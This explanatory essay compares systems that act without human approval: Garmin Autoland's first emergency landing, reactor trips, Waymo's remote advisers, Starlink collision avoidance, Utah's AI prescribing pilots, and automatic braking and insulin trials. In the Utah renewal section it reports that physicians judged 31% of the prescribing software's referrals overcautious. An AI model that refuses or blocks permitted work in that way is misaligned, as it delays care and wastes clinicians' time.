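- *Unstable flight*: the autopilot levels an aircraft that is flying erratically, and Autoland follows if the pilot stays unresponsive.
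- *Loss of cabin pressure*: on the same King Air, the autopilot turns left and descends to 15,000 feet. Autoland starts if the crew takes no action within a minute of levelling off.

Once active, Autoland sets the transponder to the emergency code 7700 and announces a mayday by radio. Autoland then normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds before turning toward an airport, which gives controllers a little time to move other traffic (UK Civil Aviation Authority, *Garmin Emergency Autoland*, 2024).

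Autoland considers airports within 200 nautical miles or the aircraft's remaining endurance, whichever is less. According to Twin & Turbine, an aviation magazine, it gives each airport a weighted score based on factors such as weather, fuel and whether there is a control tower. It is unlikely to choose a large airport, and the runway must have a published satellite-guided approach. Autoland plans a route around terrain and bad weather, lowers the flaps and wheels, and lands. It then brakes, shuts down the engines on most aircraft, and leaves the aircraft on the runway.

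Autoland's radio messages give the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the time to landing, but the system cannot act on a controller's reply. Passengers can talk to controllers by following prompts on a touchscreen. *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration, changed the controllers' rulebook so that an automatic transmission could declare an emergency, as a pilot can. Autoland therefore chooses its airport without approval from the crew or the controller.

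Autoland makes that choice with large gaps in its information. It does not detect other aircraft, and it will not abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway. Older versions might choose a closed runway, although newer ones can read digital closure notices. IFATCA's paper says that an aircraft under Autoland can follow TCAS orders, but the Civil Aviation Authority says it will not respond to them, and FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* says the two systems are not linked. The regulators are the better authority, since IFATCA appears to rely on a magazine article. If an Autoland aircraft does not follow a TCAS order, TCAS on the other aircraft may have to reverse the direction of its own order to avoid it.

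A pilot can cancel Autoland, before or after it begins to manoeuvre, by pressing the autopilot disconnect button or the autopilot button on the control panel. Depending on the aircraft, Autoland waits up to ten seconds before manoeuvring if someone pressed the Autoland button, and about two minutes if it activated automatically.

Garmin and the regulators assumed the pilot would be incapacitated when Autoland was used. Airliner systems that land in fog need two or three copies of important components, because airliners must have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that this standard would have kept Autoland out of much of the small-aircraft fleet. Regulators in the United States and Europe generally agreed to relax some requirements for an emergency system, though neither Garmin nor the FAA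 would say which ones.

The argument is sound if nobody on board can fly the aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that an automatic landing succeeded 99 times in 100. It would greatly improve the chances of passengers whose only pilot had died, but it would be much more dangerous than a landing by two healthy pilots.

### The landing of 20 December 2025

The first aircraft to land under Autoland in a real emergency had two conscious pilots on board. It was a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984. A workshop had added Autoland to it in February 2025. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, was moving it from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. According to Daleo in *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, it took off at about 1:43 p.m.

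The aircraft rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The automatic descent began, and then Autoland engaged by itself and selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* gives the fullest account, drawing on the operator's statement and recordings of the tower's radio.

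A synthetic voice on the tower frequency gave the King Air's call sign, announced "pilot incapacitation", and predicted a landing in 19 minutes. Although the aircraft was only two miles from the airport, it flew a wide circle to the southeast before lining up with the runway. The controller told other pilots that it had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway in case the crew could hear, and closed the airport to other traffic.

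The crew could talk on the emergency frequency, but not to the tower. Another pilot in the area heard someone on that frequency, speaking through what sounded like an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. One of the King Air's pilots said on a recording that it was the only frequency they could use. They would have had to cancel Autoland to get the other frequencies back. Garmin had designed the radio for frightened passengers and had thought less about what a conscious pilot would want.

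The aircraft landed safely at about 2:20 p.m. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that neither pilot needed treatment, which puzzled the local fire department. The next day the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet.

Buffalo River Aviation said that the pilots chose to leave Autoland engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, they didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure, and the system was "binary (all-or-nothing)". The company added that they monitored it and were ready to take over. The explanation is reasonable, but it comes from the pilots' employer, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current investigated the event.

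The flight manual for this aircraft limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The company relied on a general rule that lets the pilot in command depart from other rules as far as an emergency requires. But a pilot needs to know a system's limits to supervise it, and the manual did not mention that Autoland could not abandon a landing and go around. If a vehicle had entered the runway, the crew might have waited for a go-around that Autoland could not perform.

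It is also unclear whether Autoland flew a better route than the crew would have. In a reply to Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, one reader argued that the aircraft stayed at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while crossing mountains, when it could have descended to thicker air sooner over lower ground to the west. This argument is not an official finding.

The FAA said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, said it was gathering information to decide whether to do so. Neither appears to have published findings since. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event.

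### What can one landing show?

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, up from about 1,700 at the time of the Colorado landing. Walsh (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* that it was available on more than 15 models, from piston aircraft to business jets, and that nearly 250 aircraft had received it after delivery. Daleo (2026) still counted only one real-world activation in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*.

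That count leaves out an earlier incident. In September 2024, an unknown object struck a Cirrus Vision Jet approaching Austin, Texas, and the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024) records an "uncommanded activation" of Autoland soon afterwards. Autoland activated twice, for ten seconds each time. The pilot cancelled it both times and landed normally. Garmin more carefully calls the Colorado flight the first use "from start-to-finish" in an actual emergency.

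One success in one attempt is weak statistical evidence, because even a system that worked only one time in twenty could have succeeded on its first try. Most of the case for Autoland's reliability therefore still rests on Garmin's test flights and failure analysis. The two events are better evidence about activation. In Austin a capable pilot didn't want Autoland, and in Colorado two capable pilots did, but neither event was the kind of emergency Autoland was built for.

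### What do the three systems have in common?

| | TCAS with Airbus's autopilot link | Auto GCAS | Garmin Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another aircraft is on course to come too close | A pull-up is about to become too late | Button, inactivity, unstable flight or loss of cabin pressure |
| Time in which to act | About 15 to 35 seconds | A second or two | Often many minutes |
| What it may do | Change vertical speed | Roll upright and pull up | Choose an airport, fly there, land and stop |
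| How the crew cancels it | Disconnect the autopilot | Hold a paddle switch | Disconnect the autopilot |
| Record | No reliable count of collisions avoided | 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved by the early 2020s | One complete emergency landing by October 2026 |

TCAS and Auto GCAS work under similar conditions. There is too little time to ask the crew, instruments can measure the danger directly, and the system may make only one kind of manoeuvre. The manoeuvre is short, so an unnecessary one usually does little harm. Engineers can test such a system thoroughly because it has so few things to decide.

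A pilot can cancel all three systems, which makes it possible to stop a mistaken activation, as in Austin. This gives less protection than it seems to, because an unconscious pilot cannot cancel anything. Auto GCAS and Autoland must therefore be good enough to work without supervision.

Autoland departs from the pattern because it makes a long series of decisions, from choosing an airport to braking, and they affect people outside the aircraft. The King Air closed an airport to other traffic, and a blocked runway could have endangered people on the ground. Autoland also can't measure pilot incapacitation directly. It has to infer it from a lack of activity or a failure to respond, whereas Auto GCAS can calculate that the ground is close.

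Autoland usually has time to ask the crew. It acts without approval because it is designed for situations in which nobody can respond, whereas the other two systems would need to act quickly even with an excellent pilot at the controls. In Colorado the crew could respond, but they could only cancel Autoland completely or leave everything to it, including a radio message that they were incapacitated. It would have suited them better to confirm that they were awake and handle the radio themselves while Autoland continued flying. The controller would then also have known that there was somebody to talk to.

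## Which systems outside aviation decide without asking?

Fields outside aviation divide authority between people and machines in more varied ways. In a nuclear plant, either the protection system or the operators can shut down the reactor without the other's agreement. A robotaxi requests advice from remote staff but can reject it. Some satellites plan and fly their own manoeuvres to avoid collisions. In Utah, software that prescribes medicine gains authority in stages.

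### How a reactor shuts itself down

A nuclear power reactor has a protection system separate from the equipment that normally runs it. This system measures quantities such as the reactor's power and its coolant's pressure, temperature and flow. If one of them crosses a fixed limit, the system shuts down, or "trips", the reactor. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electric coils hold the control rods above the core. The protection system cuts the current, the rods fall, and the chain reaction stops within a few seconds. The rods also fall if the coils lose power for some other reason.

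A single faulty sensor could make the system miss an emergency or trip a healthy reactor. Many plants therefore measure each quantity through four separate channels and trip the reactor when at least two of them call for it. Suppose each channel has a probability p of missing a real emergency, and the channels fail independently. The system then misses the emergency only if three or four channels fail:

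chance of a missed emergency = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

If p is 1%, this comes to about 4 in a million. If q is the chance that a channel wrongly calls for a trip, a false trip needs at least two such channels:

chance of a false trip = 6q²(1 − q)² + 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

If q is also 1%, this is about 6 in 10,000. Other voting rules give different results with the same channels:

| Channels needed for a trip | Missed emergency | False trip |
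|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |

Tripping the reactor when any two of the four channels call for it makes a missed emergency much less likely than a false trip. This is sensible because a false trip mainly costs the owner some electricity sales, while a missed emergency could damage the core. The rule also lets technicians take one channel out of service for testing, since the other three can still trip the reactor if one of them fails.

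The calculation's weak point is its assumption that channels fail independently. Suppose one channel failure in twenty comes from a shared cause that disables all four, such as a technician miscalibrating them. The chance of a missed emergency is then at least 5% of 1%, or 1 in 2,000, more than a hundred times the chance the formula gives.

Parts downstream of the vote can also fail together. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the protection system sent a shutdown signal, but both circuit breakers that should have cut the current failed to open. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. US regulators later required plants to add backup equipment of a different design.

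Operators can trip the reactor whenever they like, and the system can't override them. They normally can't stop a trip that the system has started, and once the rods have fallen, they have to go through a restart.

### Why operators get no credit for the first minutes

A reactor is still dangerous after a trip because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Just after the trip, this heat is about 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power, or around 200 megawatts for a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. Other automatic systems therefore start emergency cooling if the normal cooling fails.

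Before a plant can operate, its owner has to present a safety case, a documented argument that the plant can survive a list of possible accidents. Designers in Britain and Germany typically don't rely on operator actions in this argument for the first 30 minutes after an accident begins, and some older American designs used 10 minutes. The automatic systems have to keep the plant safe on their own during that time.

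Operators need this time to work out what has gone wrong, often with many alarms sounding at once. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, emergency cooling started automatically after about two minutes. The operators believed, because of a misleading water-level reading, that the reactor had too much water, and they cut the cooling back a few minutes later.

The 30-minute rule ensures that the plant can survive if operators do nothing. It still allows them to act early, so it can't protect the plant from operators who do the wrong thing, as at Three Mile Island. To guard against such mistakes, designers have to make it hard to switch off cooling that the reactor still needs.

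### Who approves whom in a robotaxi?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses remote agents to advise its driving software rather than approve its decisions. When a car cannot interpret a situation, such as traffic cones that may or may not close a lane, it sends a question to an agent, who answers or suggests a path. The software can then use or reject the advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo had earlier compared the arrangement to "phone-a-friend" in *Fleet response* (2024).

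The agents do not watch the cars continuously, and a car does not need their permission to drive. Between a car and the agents, the car therefore has almost all the authority over its path.

Remote agents would be too slow to approve ordinary driving. Waymo says the typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 13 feet during the round trip to an American centre and 22 feet during one to a centre abroad, even before the agent starts to decide. There are also too few agents. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

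The car's power to reject advice protects passengers from some of the agents' mistakes. If an agent says that a lane is clear and a cyclist then rides into it, the car can still brake. This power gives less protection when the car has asked for help because it cannot determine whether a road is closed, since it then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In that case, the car may have no more real authority over the decision than a pilot who accepts every proposal without reading it.

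People can take over some of the car's authority in unusual situations. Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that some American staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to get it out of a traffic lane. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that this had happened only in training. Tesla gives its remote staff more authority. They can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, according to a report from Markey's office.

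Someone at the scene can also take the wheel of a Waymo, though not instantly. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) describes an incident in which a police officer in contact with the company took nearly a minute to switch off the automatic driving and move the car into a garage. If nobody is available to help, the car can usually stop and wait. Stopping is safe on a quiet street but not in the path of an ambulance, and it can block whole junctions if many cars need help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

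### How safe are the robotaxis?

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company counted about 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and about 80% fewer involving any injury, than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

Waymo makes this comparison itself, and the figures for human drivers need adjustment because drivers don't report many minor crashes. The difference is probably too large for such adjustments to explain all of it. But we can't yet learn much about deaths from these figures. Americans suffer a little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only one or two in 127 million, and a single additional fatal crash would change the rate greatly. By February 2026 the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, so better evidence on deaths should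 be available fairly soon.

The figures also describe the cars and their remote advisers together, so they don't show how safe the cars would be without advice or how often the advice was wrong. The combined record is what matters to a passenger, but a company that wanted to copy Waymo's cars without the remote staff could not rely on it.

### When a satellite moves out of the way

Two satellites in low orbit can approach each other at more than 10 kilometres per second, and a collision would leave fragments that endanger other satellites for years. Operators usually have days of warning because tracking stations can predict close approaches.

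*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes a scale that separates planning a response from having authority to carry it out. At Level 2, a spacecraft can forecast a risk and plan a response, but people on the ground must start any action. At Level 3, it can act on such a plan "without ground approval". SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites act without approval to avoid collisions. They receive the predicted paths of nearby objects, calculate the risk of collision and, if it is high enough, plan and fly a manoeuvre.

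The risk depends on how close the objects should pass and how uncertain that prediction is. A simplified formula applies if the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the path:

chance of collision ≈ (R² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted distance between them, and σ is the typical error in that distance along each direction. For R = 10 metres and σ = 200 metres, a predicted distance of 450 metres gives a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and a distance of 820 metres gives about 3 in 10 million.

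Many operators consider a manoeuvre when the chance of collision reaches 1 in 10,000. By 2025, SpaceX had set its satellites to move at 3 in 10 million. In this example, a Starlink satellite would manoeuvre for objects predicted to pass nearly twice as far away as the 1 in 10,000 threshold would require. SpaceX reported about 144,000 manoeuvres to US regulators for the six months to May 2025, and roughly 300,000 for the whole year.

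Nearly all of these manoeuvres were unnecessary because the objects would have missed each other anyway. At a collision risk of 3 in 10 million, it would take more than three million manoeuvres on average to prevent one collision. Each manoeuvre uses little propellant if it is made early. Changing a satellite's speed by one centimetre per second 12 hours ahead moves it more than a kilometre along its orbit. Waiting would give better tracking data and avoid some unnecessary manoeuvres, but the remaining ones would need more propellant.

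Frequent manoeuvres also make a satellite's path harder for others to predict. If two operators react to the same warning, each satellite could move into the other's new path. TCAS units on airliners coordinate by radio within seconds to avoid this, but satellites from different operators generally have no such link, and no binding international rule specifies which one must move.

In September 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) and SpaceX tried to agree by email on how to avoid a possible collision between their satellites. SpaceX at first did not plan to move its satellite away from Aeolus, an ESA satellite that measured winds. The estimated collision risk then rose above 1 in 1,000, but a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept its engineer from seeing later messages, and ESA moved Aeolus.

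NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that Starlink satellites would move to avoid collisions while NASA's spacecraft normally stayed on course. NASA gave up some freedom to manoeuvre so that the automatic system could predict what NASA's spacecraft would do. The satellite operator OneWeb described the reverse arrangement that same year, saying SpaceX had switched off automatic avoidance on one satellite so that OneWeb could safely move its own. SpaceX disputed OneWeb's account of how dangerous the encounter was.

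These arrangements depend on operators sharing their plans. SpaceX reports that in late 2025 another operator's satellite changed course without notice five hours before it was due to pass a Starlink satellite, cutting the predicted gap from about 9 kilometres to 60 metres. The Starlink satellite planned a new manoeuvre within an hour of the tracking system detecting the change. A team coordinating by email might have responded as quickly, but could not have done so reliably.

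### How Utah gives prescribing software its authority

Designers set the division of authority in advance for the reactor, the car and the satellite. In Utah, the division changes as software builds a record with patients. The state can waive a licensing rule for one company for a limited time, usually 12 months at first.

Nolla Health began such a pilot on 5 October 2026 for adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces, and the software selects a treatment from a short list of creams and gels. It may not prescribe pills, and it must stop or pass the case to a clinician if, for example, the acne is severe or the patient is pregnant.

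There are three stages, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

1. *The first 100 patients*: a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. *Up to the 500th patient*: the software issues prescriptions, and physicians review its decisions afterwards.
3. *Later patients*: physicians check a weekly sample.

Other accounts differ on the details. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about 500 more patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the first stage requires approval from two independent physicians, and the last requires a monthly sample of at least 10%.

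In all of these versions, the software gains its authority at the start of the second stage, when prior approval ends. Moving to the third stage only reduces the chance that someone finds a mistake. The pharmacist remains a separate check and can still question a prescription.

The software can leave the first stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", the rules that force it to block a case or pass it to a person. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks for this record over "hundreds of cases", but the first stage has only 100 patients.

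A clean record over 100 patients would also be weaker evidence than it sounds. If only ten of them had a condition that should trigger a hard stop, software that misses a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps if enough of them were patients the software should have turned away.

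The state can also withdraw authority. A report of a severe adverse event must reach regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then resume reviewing every prescription. Nolla does not appear to have published results from the pilot yet.

### What the earlier renewal pilot found

Doctronic's pilot, which began in January 2026, covers a narrower decision. Its software renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, from a list of about 190 medicines, and cannot change the dose. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal is issued, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Originally the software could advance after 250 requests in total. The new rule is better because we would learn little from 250 routine blood pressure renewals about whether the software could safely renew a drug for heart rhythm.

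Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot, when physicians were still reviewing every request. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

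In 1,000 such requests, the software would recommend about 65 renewals that a physician wanted to investigate further, and refer about 87 patients unnecessarily. An unnecessary referral takes up a physician's time, whereas a renewal without a needed blood test could harm the patient. A single agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these errors. It should also be compared with the rate at which physicians agree with each other, since they sometimes disagree. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. This is encouraging, though two physicians who see the same incomplete record could agree and both be wrong.

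Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites January to September data that journalists obtained from the state. Of 2,317 requests, the software completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the software. We can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many renewals they reviewed. Doctronic's own figures are 97% agreement and no adverse events.

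The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued, among other things, that a renewal involves reassessing the patient. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no public evidence that the software can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. If it can't, this is a more serious problem than the agreement rate, because the software can't refer a patient over a bad kidney test it never receives.

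### Time, reversibility and doing nothing

| | Time to decide | Can someone undo the action? | Is doing nothing safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | Seconds | Yes, by restarting later | No |
| Robotaxi braking or steering | Often under a second | Sometimes, but not after a crash | No |
| Robotaxi at an unclear road closure | Seconds to minutes | Usually | Usually, if the car has stopped somewhere safe |
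| Satellite manoeuvre | Usually hours or days | Yes, for some propellant | Almost always, but a collision is permanent |
| Acne prescription | Days | Mostly, by stopping the treatment | Yes |
| Renewal of a heart medicine | Days, until the patient runs out | Only if someone notices in time | Not for long |

The case for acting without approval is clearest for a reactor's automatic shutdown system. It has little time to act, an unnecessary shutdown does limited harm, and failing to shut down could be disastrous. A robotaxi has equally little time to brake or steer, but a mistake can cause a crash, so it needs much better judgment than a system that can only shut something down. Waymo's cars request advice mainly about decisions that can wait.

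Satellites and prescribing software usually have time to wait for approval, but their operators let them act without it mainly because there are so many decisions. Starlink's 300,000 manoeuvres a year average one every 105 seconds. SpaceX could hire people to approve them, but most approvals would concern risks of less than one in a million, and the staff would probably soon stop examining them closely. Utah has a shortage of health workers, so physicians who approve routine prescriptions have less time for other patients.

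This is a weaker reason for giving up prior approval than a lack of time, because the operator can hire more people. The case for letting the software act alone therefore depends more on how well it decides compared with the person it replaces. An acne patient loses little by waiting a day for a physician, so the software needs to be about as safe as the physician to justify acting alone. For someone about to run out of heart medicine, a delay could be dangerous, but so could a mistaken renewal. A short emergency supply, followed by a physician's review, would reduce both risks.

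## Is it safer for the system to act, or to wait for a person?

The more informative comparison is between two systems that detect danger equally well, one that acts on its own and one that waits for a person. An automatic system usually has better sensors than an unaided person as well as more authority, so comparing those two doesn't show which difference affected safety. Cars, airliners and insulin pumps allow something close to the first comparison, though something else always differs too.

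### Cars that warn and cars that brake

Many cars can detect that they are about to hit the vehicle ahead. Some only sound a warning, while others also brake by themselves. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 US states between 2010 and 2014 to compare cars that had these options with cars of the same models that lacked them. Warnings alone cut the rate of crashes into the vehicle ahead by 27%, and warnings with automatic braking cut it by 50%. For crashes that injured someone, the reductions were 20% and 56%.

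A simpler system, which worked only up to 19 miles per hour and braked without warning the driver, cut these crashes by 43%. This is weak evidence that braking matters more than alerting the driver. But people who buy optional safety equipment may be more careful drivers, and some of the cars with only warnings came from different manufacturers than the cars with braking, so their sensors may also have differed.

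PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, later made the same comparison with more data in PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022). It did not know how far each car had travelled. Instead, it counted how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead for every time another vehicle ran into them from behind:

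reduction = 1 − (A₁ ÷ B₁) ÷ (A₀ ÷ B₀)

Here A is the number of crashes into the vehicle ahead, B is the number of crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, and 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without the equipment. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and similar factors. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Crashes into the vehicle ahead | Warning only | Warning and braking |
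|---|---|---|
| All | 16% fewer (13 to 20) | 49% fewer (48 to 50) |
| With an injury | 19% fewer (13 to 25) | 53% fewer (51 to 54) |
| With a serious or fatal injury | 21% fewer (−7 to 41) | 42% fewer (33 to 50) |

Of every 100 such crashes that unequipped cars would have, about 84 still happen with a warning and 51 with braking.

The formula assumes that a car's equipment does not affect how often other vehicles hit it from behind. Cicchino's results cast some doubt on this. Other vehicles rear-ended cars with warnings and braking 20% more often, perhaps because those cars stopped more suddenly, and cars with warnings alone 13% less often. If the same were true of the cars in the PARTS data, the real reductions would be about 39% for braking and 27% for warnings. PARTS got similar results when it repeated its analysis with a different type of crash as the baseline, so the distortion is probably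 smaller than these figures imply. Still, letting the car act can lead to sudden braking, which puts people in the car behind at some risk.

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), which covered 98 million vehicles and crashes in 16 states, found that the reduction in crashes with automatic braking rose from 46% for the 2015–2017 model years to 52% for 2021–2023. The study has no warning-only group because few new cars now have a warning without braking, so the 2022 figures remain the partnership's best comparison of warnings alone with automatic braking.

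A later analysis of the same vehicles, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), shows that letting the car act helps much less in some other tasks. Cars that warned drivers about drifting out of their lane ran off the road about 2% less often, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Cars that also steered back into the lane ran off the road about 5% less often. Drivers often switch lane systems off, and PARTS knew only what equipment each car had when it left the factory, so the systems could be more effective when they are on. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists cut crashes with them by only about 9%, probably because they are harder to detect in time than the back of a car.

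Heavy trucks are an exception to the pattern. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems in reducing large truck real-world crash rates* covers trucks on American motorways from 2017 to 2019. Compared with trucks that had neither system, those with warnings ran into other vehicles about 44% less often and those with automatic braking about 41% less often, so braking showed no added benefit over warnings. Professional drivers may respond better to warnings than other drivers do, but the companies that bought each system may also have differed.

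### How often do pilots follow TCAS?

On most airliners, TCAS is only useful if the pilot follows its orders promptly. Two researchers at Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, checked whether pilots do, using a year of radar data from about nine million flight hours over the busiest parts of Europe. TCAS orders are rare, and the data included 1,176 that lasted long enough to judge.

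Measured pilot compliance with TCAS resolution advisories (RAs) depends heavily on how compliance is defined. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) applied a strict industry standard, which checks whether the aircraft has reached the ordered vertical speed after eight seconds. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) added a more lenient method that allows for reaction time and how fast the aircraft can change its vertical speed.

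| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24%, including no response | 31% |
| No response | Counted above | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The lenient method is fairer. TCAS is designed around a five-second pilot reaction time, and a level aircraft then needs about three more seconds to reach the ordered descent rate, so even a pilot who reacted exactly as expected would narrowly fail the strict test. In most of the apparent "opposite" responses, the aircraft was climbing or descending quickly when TCAS issued an instruction to level off, and the pilot levelled off late.

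About two thirds of the orders were to level off. TCAS often gives such an order when two aircraft are converging quickly but would have levelled off 1,000 feet apart anyway, so a slow response may do no harm. Orders to climb or descend are usually more urgent, and compliance was worse. Airbus reports that pilots followed 33.7% of these orders correctly. Of the 38 crews who received one in level flight, 24 had made no marked change after eight seconds.

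There is some evidence that safety was reduced when pilots did not respond promptly to an order to climb or descend. In close encounters, aircraft whose pilots followed the order passed an average of about 460 feet above or below the other aircraft. The average was about 280 feet when pilots had not responded after eight seconds. These averages come from only seven and 26 cases, and the encounters may have differed in other ways.

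*TCAS RA Survey* covers 3,800 pilots surveyed by Eurocontrol and the airline association IATA. About 15% of those who had received a TCAS order in the previous five years had been involved in an event where the crew did not follow one. Eurocontrol says the main reason was that pilots could see the other aircraft. A pilot who can see the traffic may know better than TCAS, or may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

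An autopilot link removes the delay. SESAR JU, a European air traffic research partnership, modelled automatic responses on every aircraft with TCAS and found significant benefits if the aircraft responded within four seconds. A comparison of real flights would be more convincing, and it should be possible because about a third of Airbus A320-family and A330 aircraft had the link by September 2021, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. But the radar study grouped aircraft by type and did not separate them by whether they had the link.

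### A randomised trial of automatic insulin

The evidence from cars and airliners is only observational, because nobody assigned the equipment at random. Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned insulin pumps in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood sugar down, but too much can cause unconsciousness or death.

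All 168 participants had an insulin pump and a sensor that measured their glucose every few minutes. For 56, the sensor displayed the readings and sounded alarms, and they decided how to change the dose. For the other 112, software also predicted their glucose and adjusted the insulin without approval. They still had to tell the pump about meals, so the software controlled only background insulin and corrections.

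After six months, people using the automatic system spent 71% of the time with their glucose in the target range, up from 61% before the trial. The other group stayed at 59%. After adjustment for the starting values, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The automatic system also slightly reduced the time spent with dangerously low glucose, which matters because a system could easily improve average glucose by giving too much insulin. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One person in the automatic group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin, after a problem with the pump's tubing.

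Random assignment rules out the possibility that more careful patients chose the automatic system. But the participants knew which system they had, and the software predicted and calculated doses as well as acting without approval. A pump that proposed each change and waited for approval would separate these effects. But at one adjustment every five minutes, it would need approval up to 288 times a day, including about a hundred times while the patient slept. For this task, making frequent adjustments almost requires giving up prior approval.

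### When acting less readily saved lives

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and treats a dangerously fast one with rapid pacing pulses or a shock. It can't wait for a person to approve treatment, because the patient may soon lose consciousness. Its designers and doctors can still decide in advance how fast the heart must beat before it acts and how long it should delay treatment.

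The MADIT-RIT trial, which Moss and colleagues (2012) reported in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three settings:

- *Conventional*: treat a heart rate of 170 to 199 beats per minute after 2.5 seconds, and anything faster after one second.
- *High-rate*: treat only rates of 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds.
- *Delayed*: wait 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, and 2.5 seconds at 250 or more.

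Over an average of 1.4 years, about 20% of patients with the conventional setting received treatment for a rhythm that did not need it, such as a harmless fast heartbeat, compared with about 4% with the high-rate setting and about 5% with the delayed setting. The death rate was also lower with the high-rate setting (3.2%) and the delayed setting (4.3%) than with the conventional setting (6.6%).

Patients whose devices were set to treat less readily also received far fewer treatments that doctors had classified as appropriate. They did not die more often, so many of those dangerous rhythms must have stopped by themselves. When a device treats a rhythm within seconds, no one can tell whether it would have stopped without treatment, so the device's record of successful treatments will make it look more useful than it is. The same problem affects counts of collisions that TCAS has prevented.

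The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on unnecessary treatment. Only 71 patients died, and the reduction in deaths with the delayed setting could have been due to chance. It is also unclear how unnecessary treatments might have killed patients, since most were pacing pulses, not shocks. Even so, professional guidance has since moved toward longer delays and higher thresholds.

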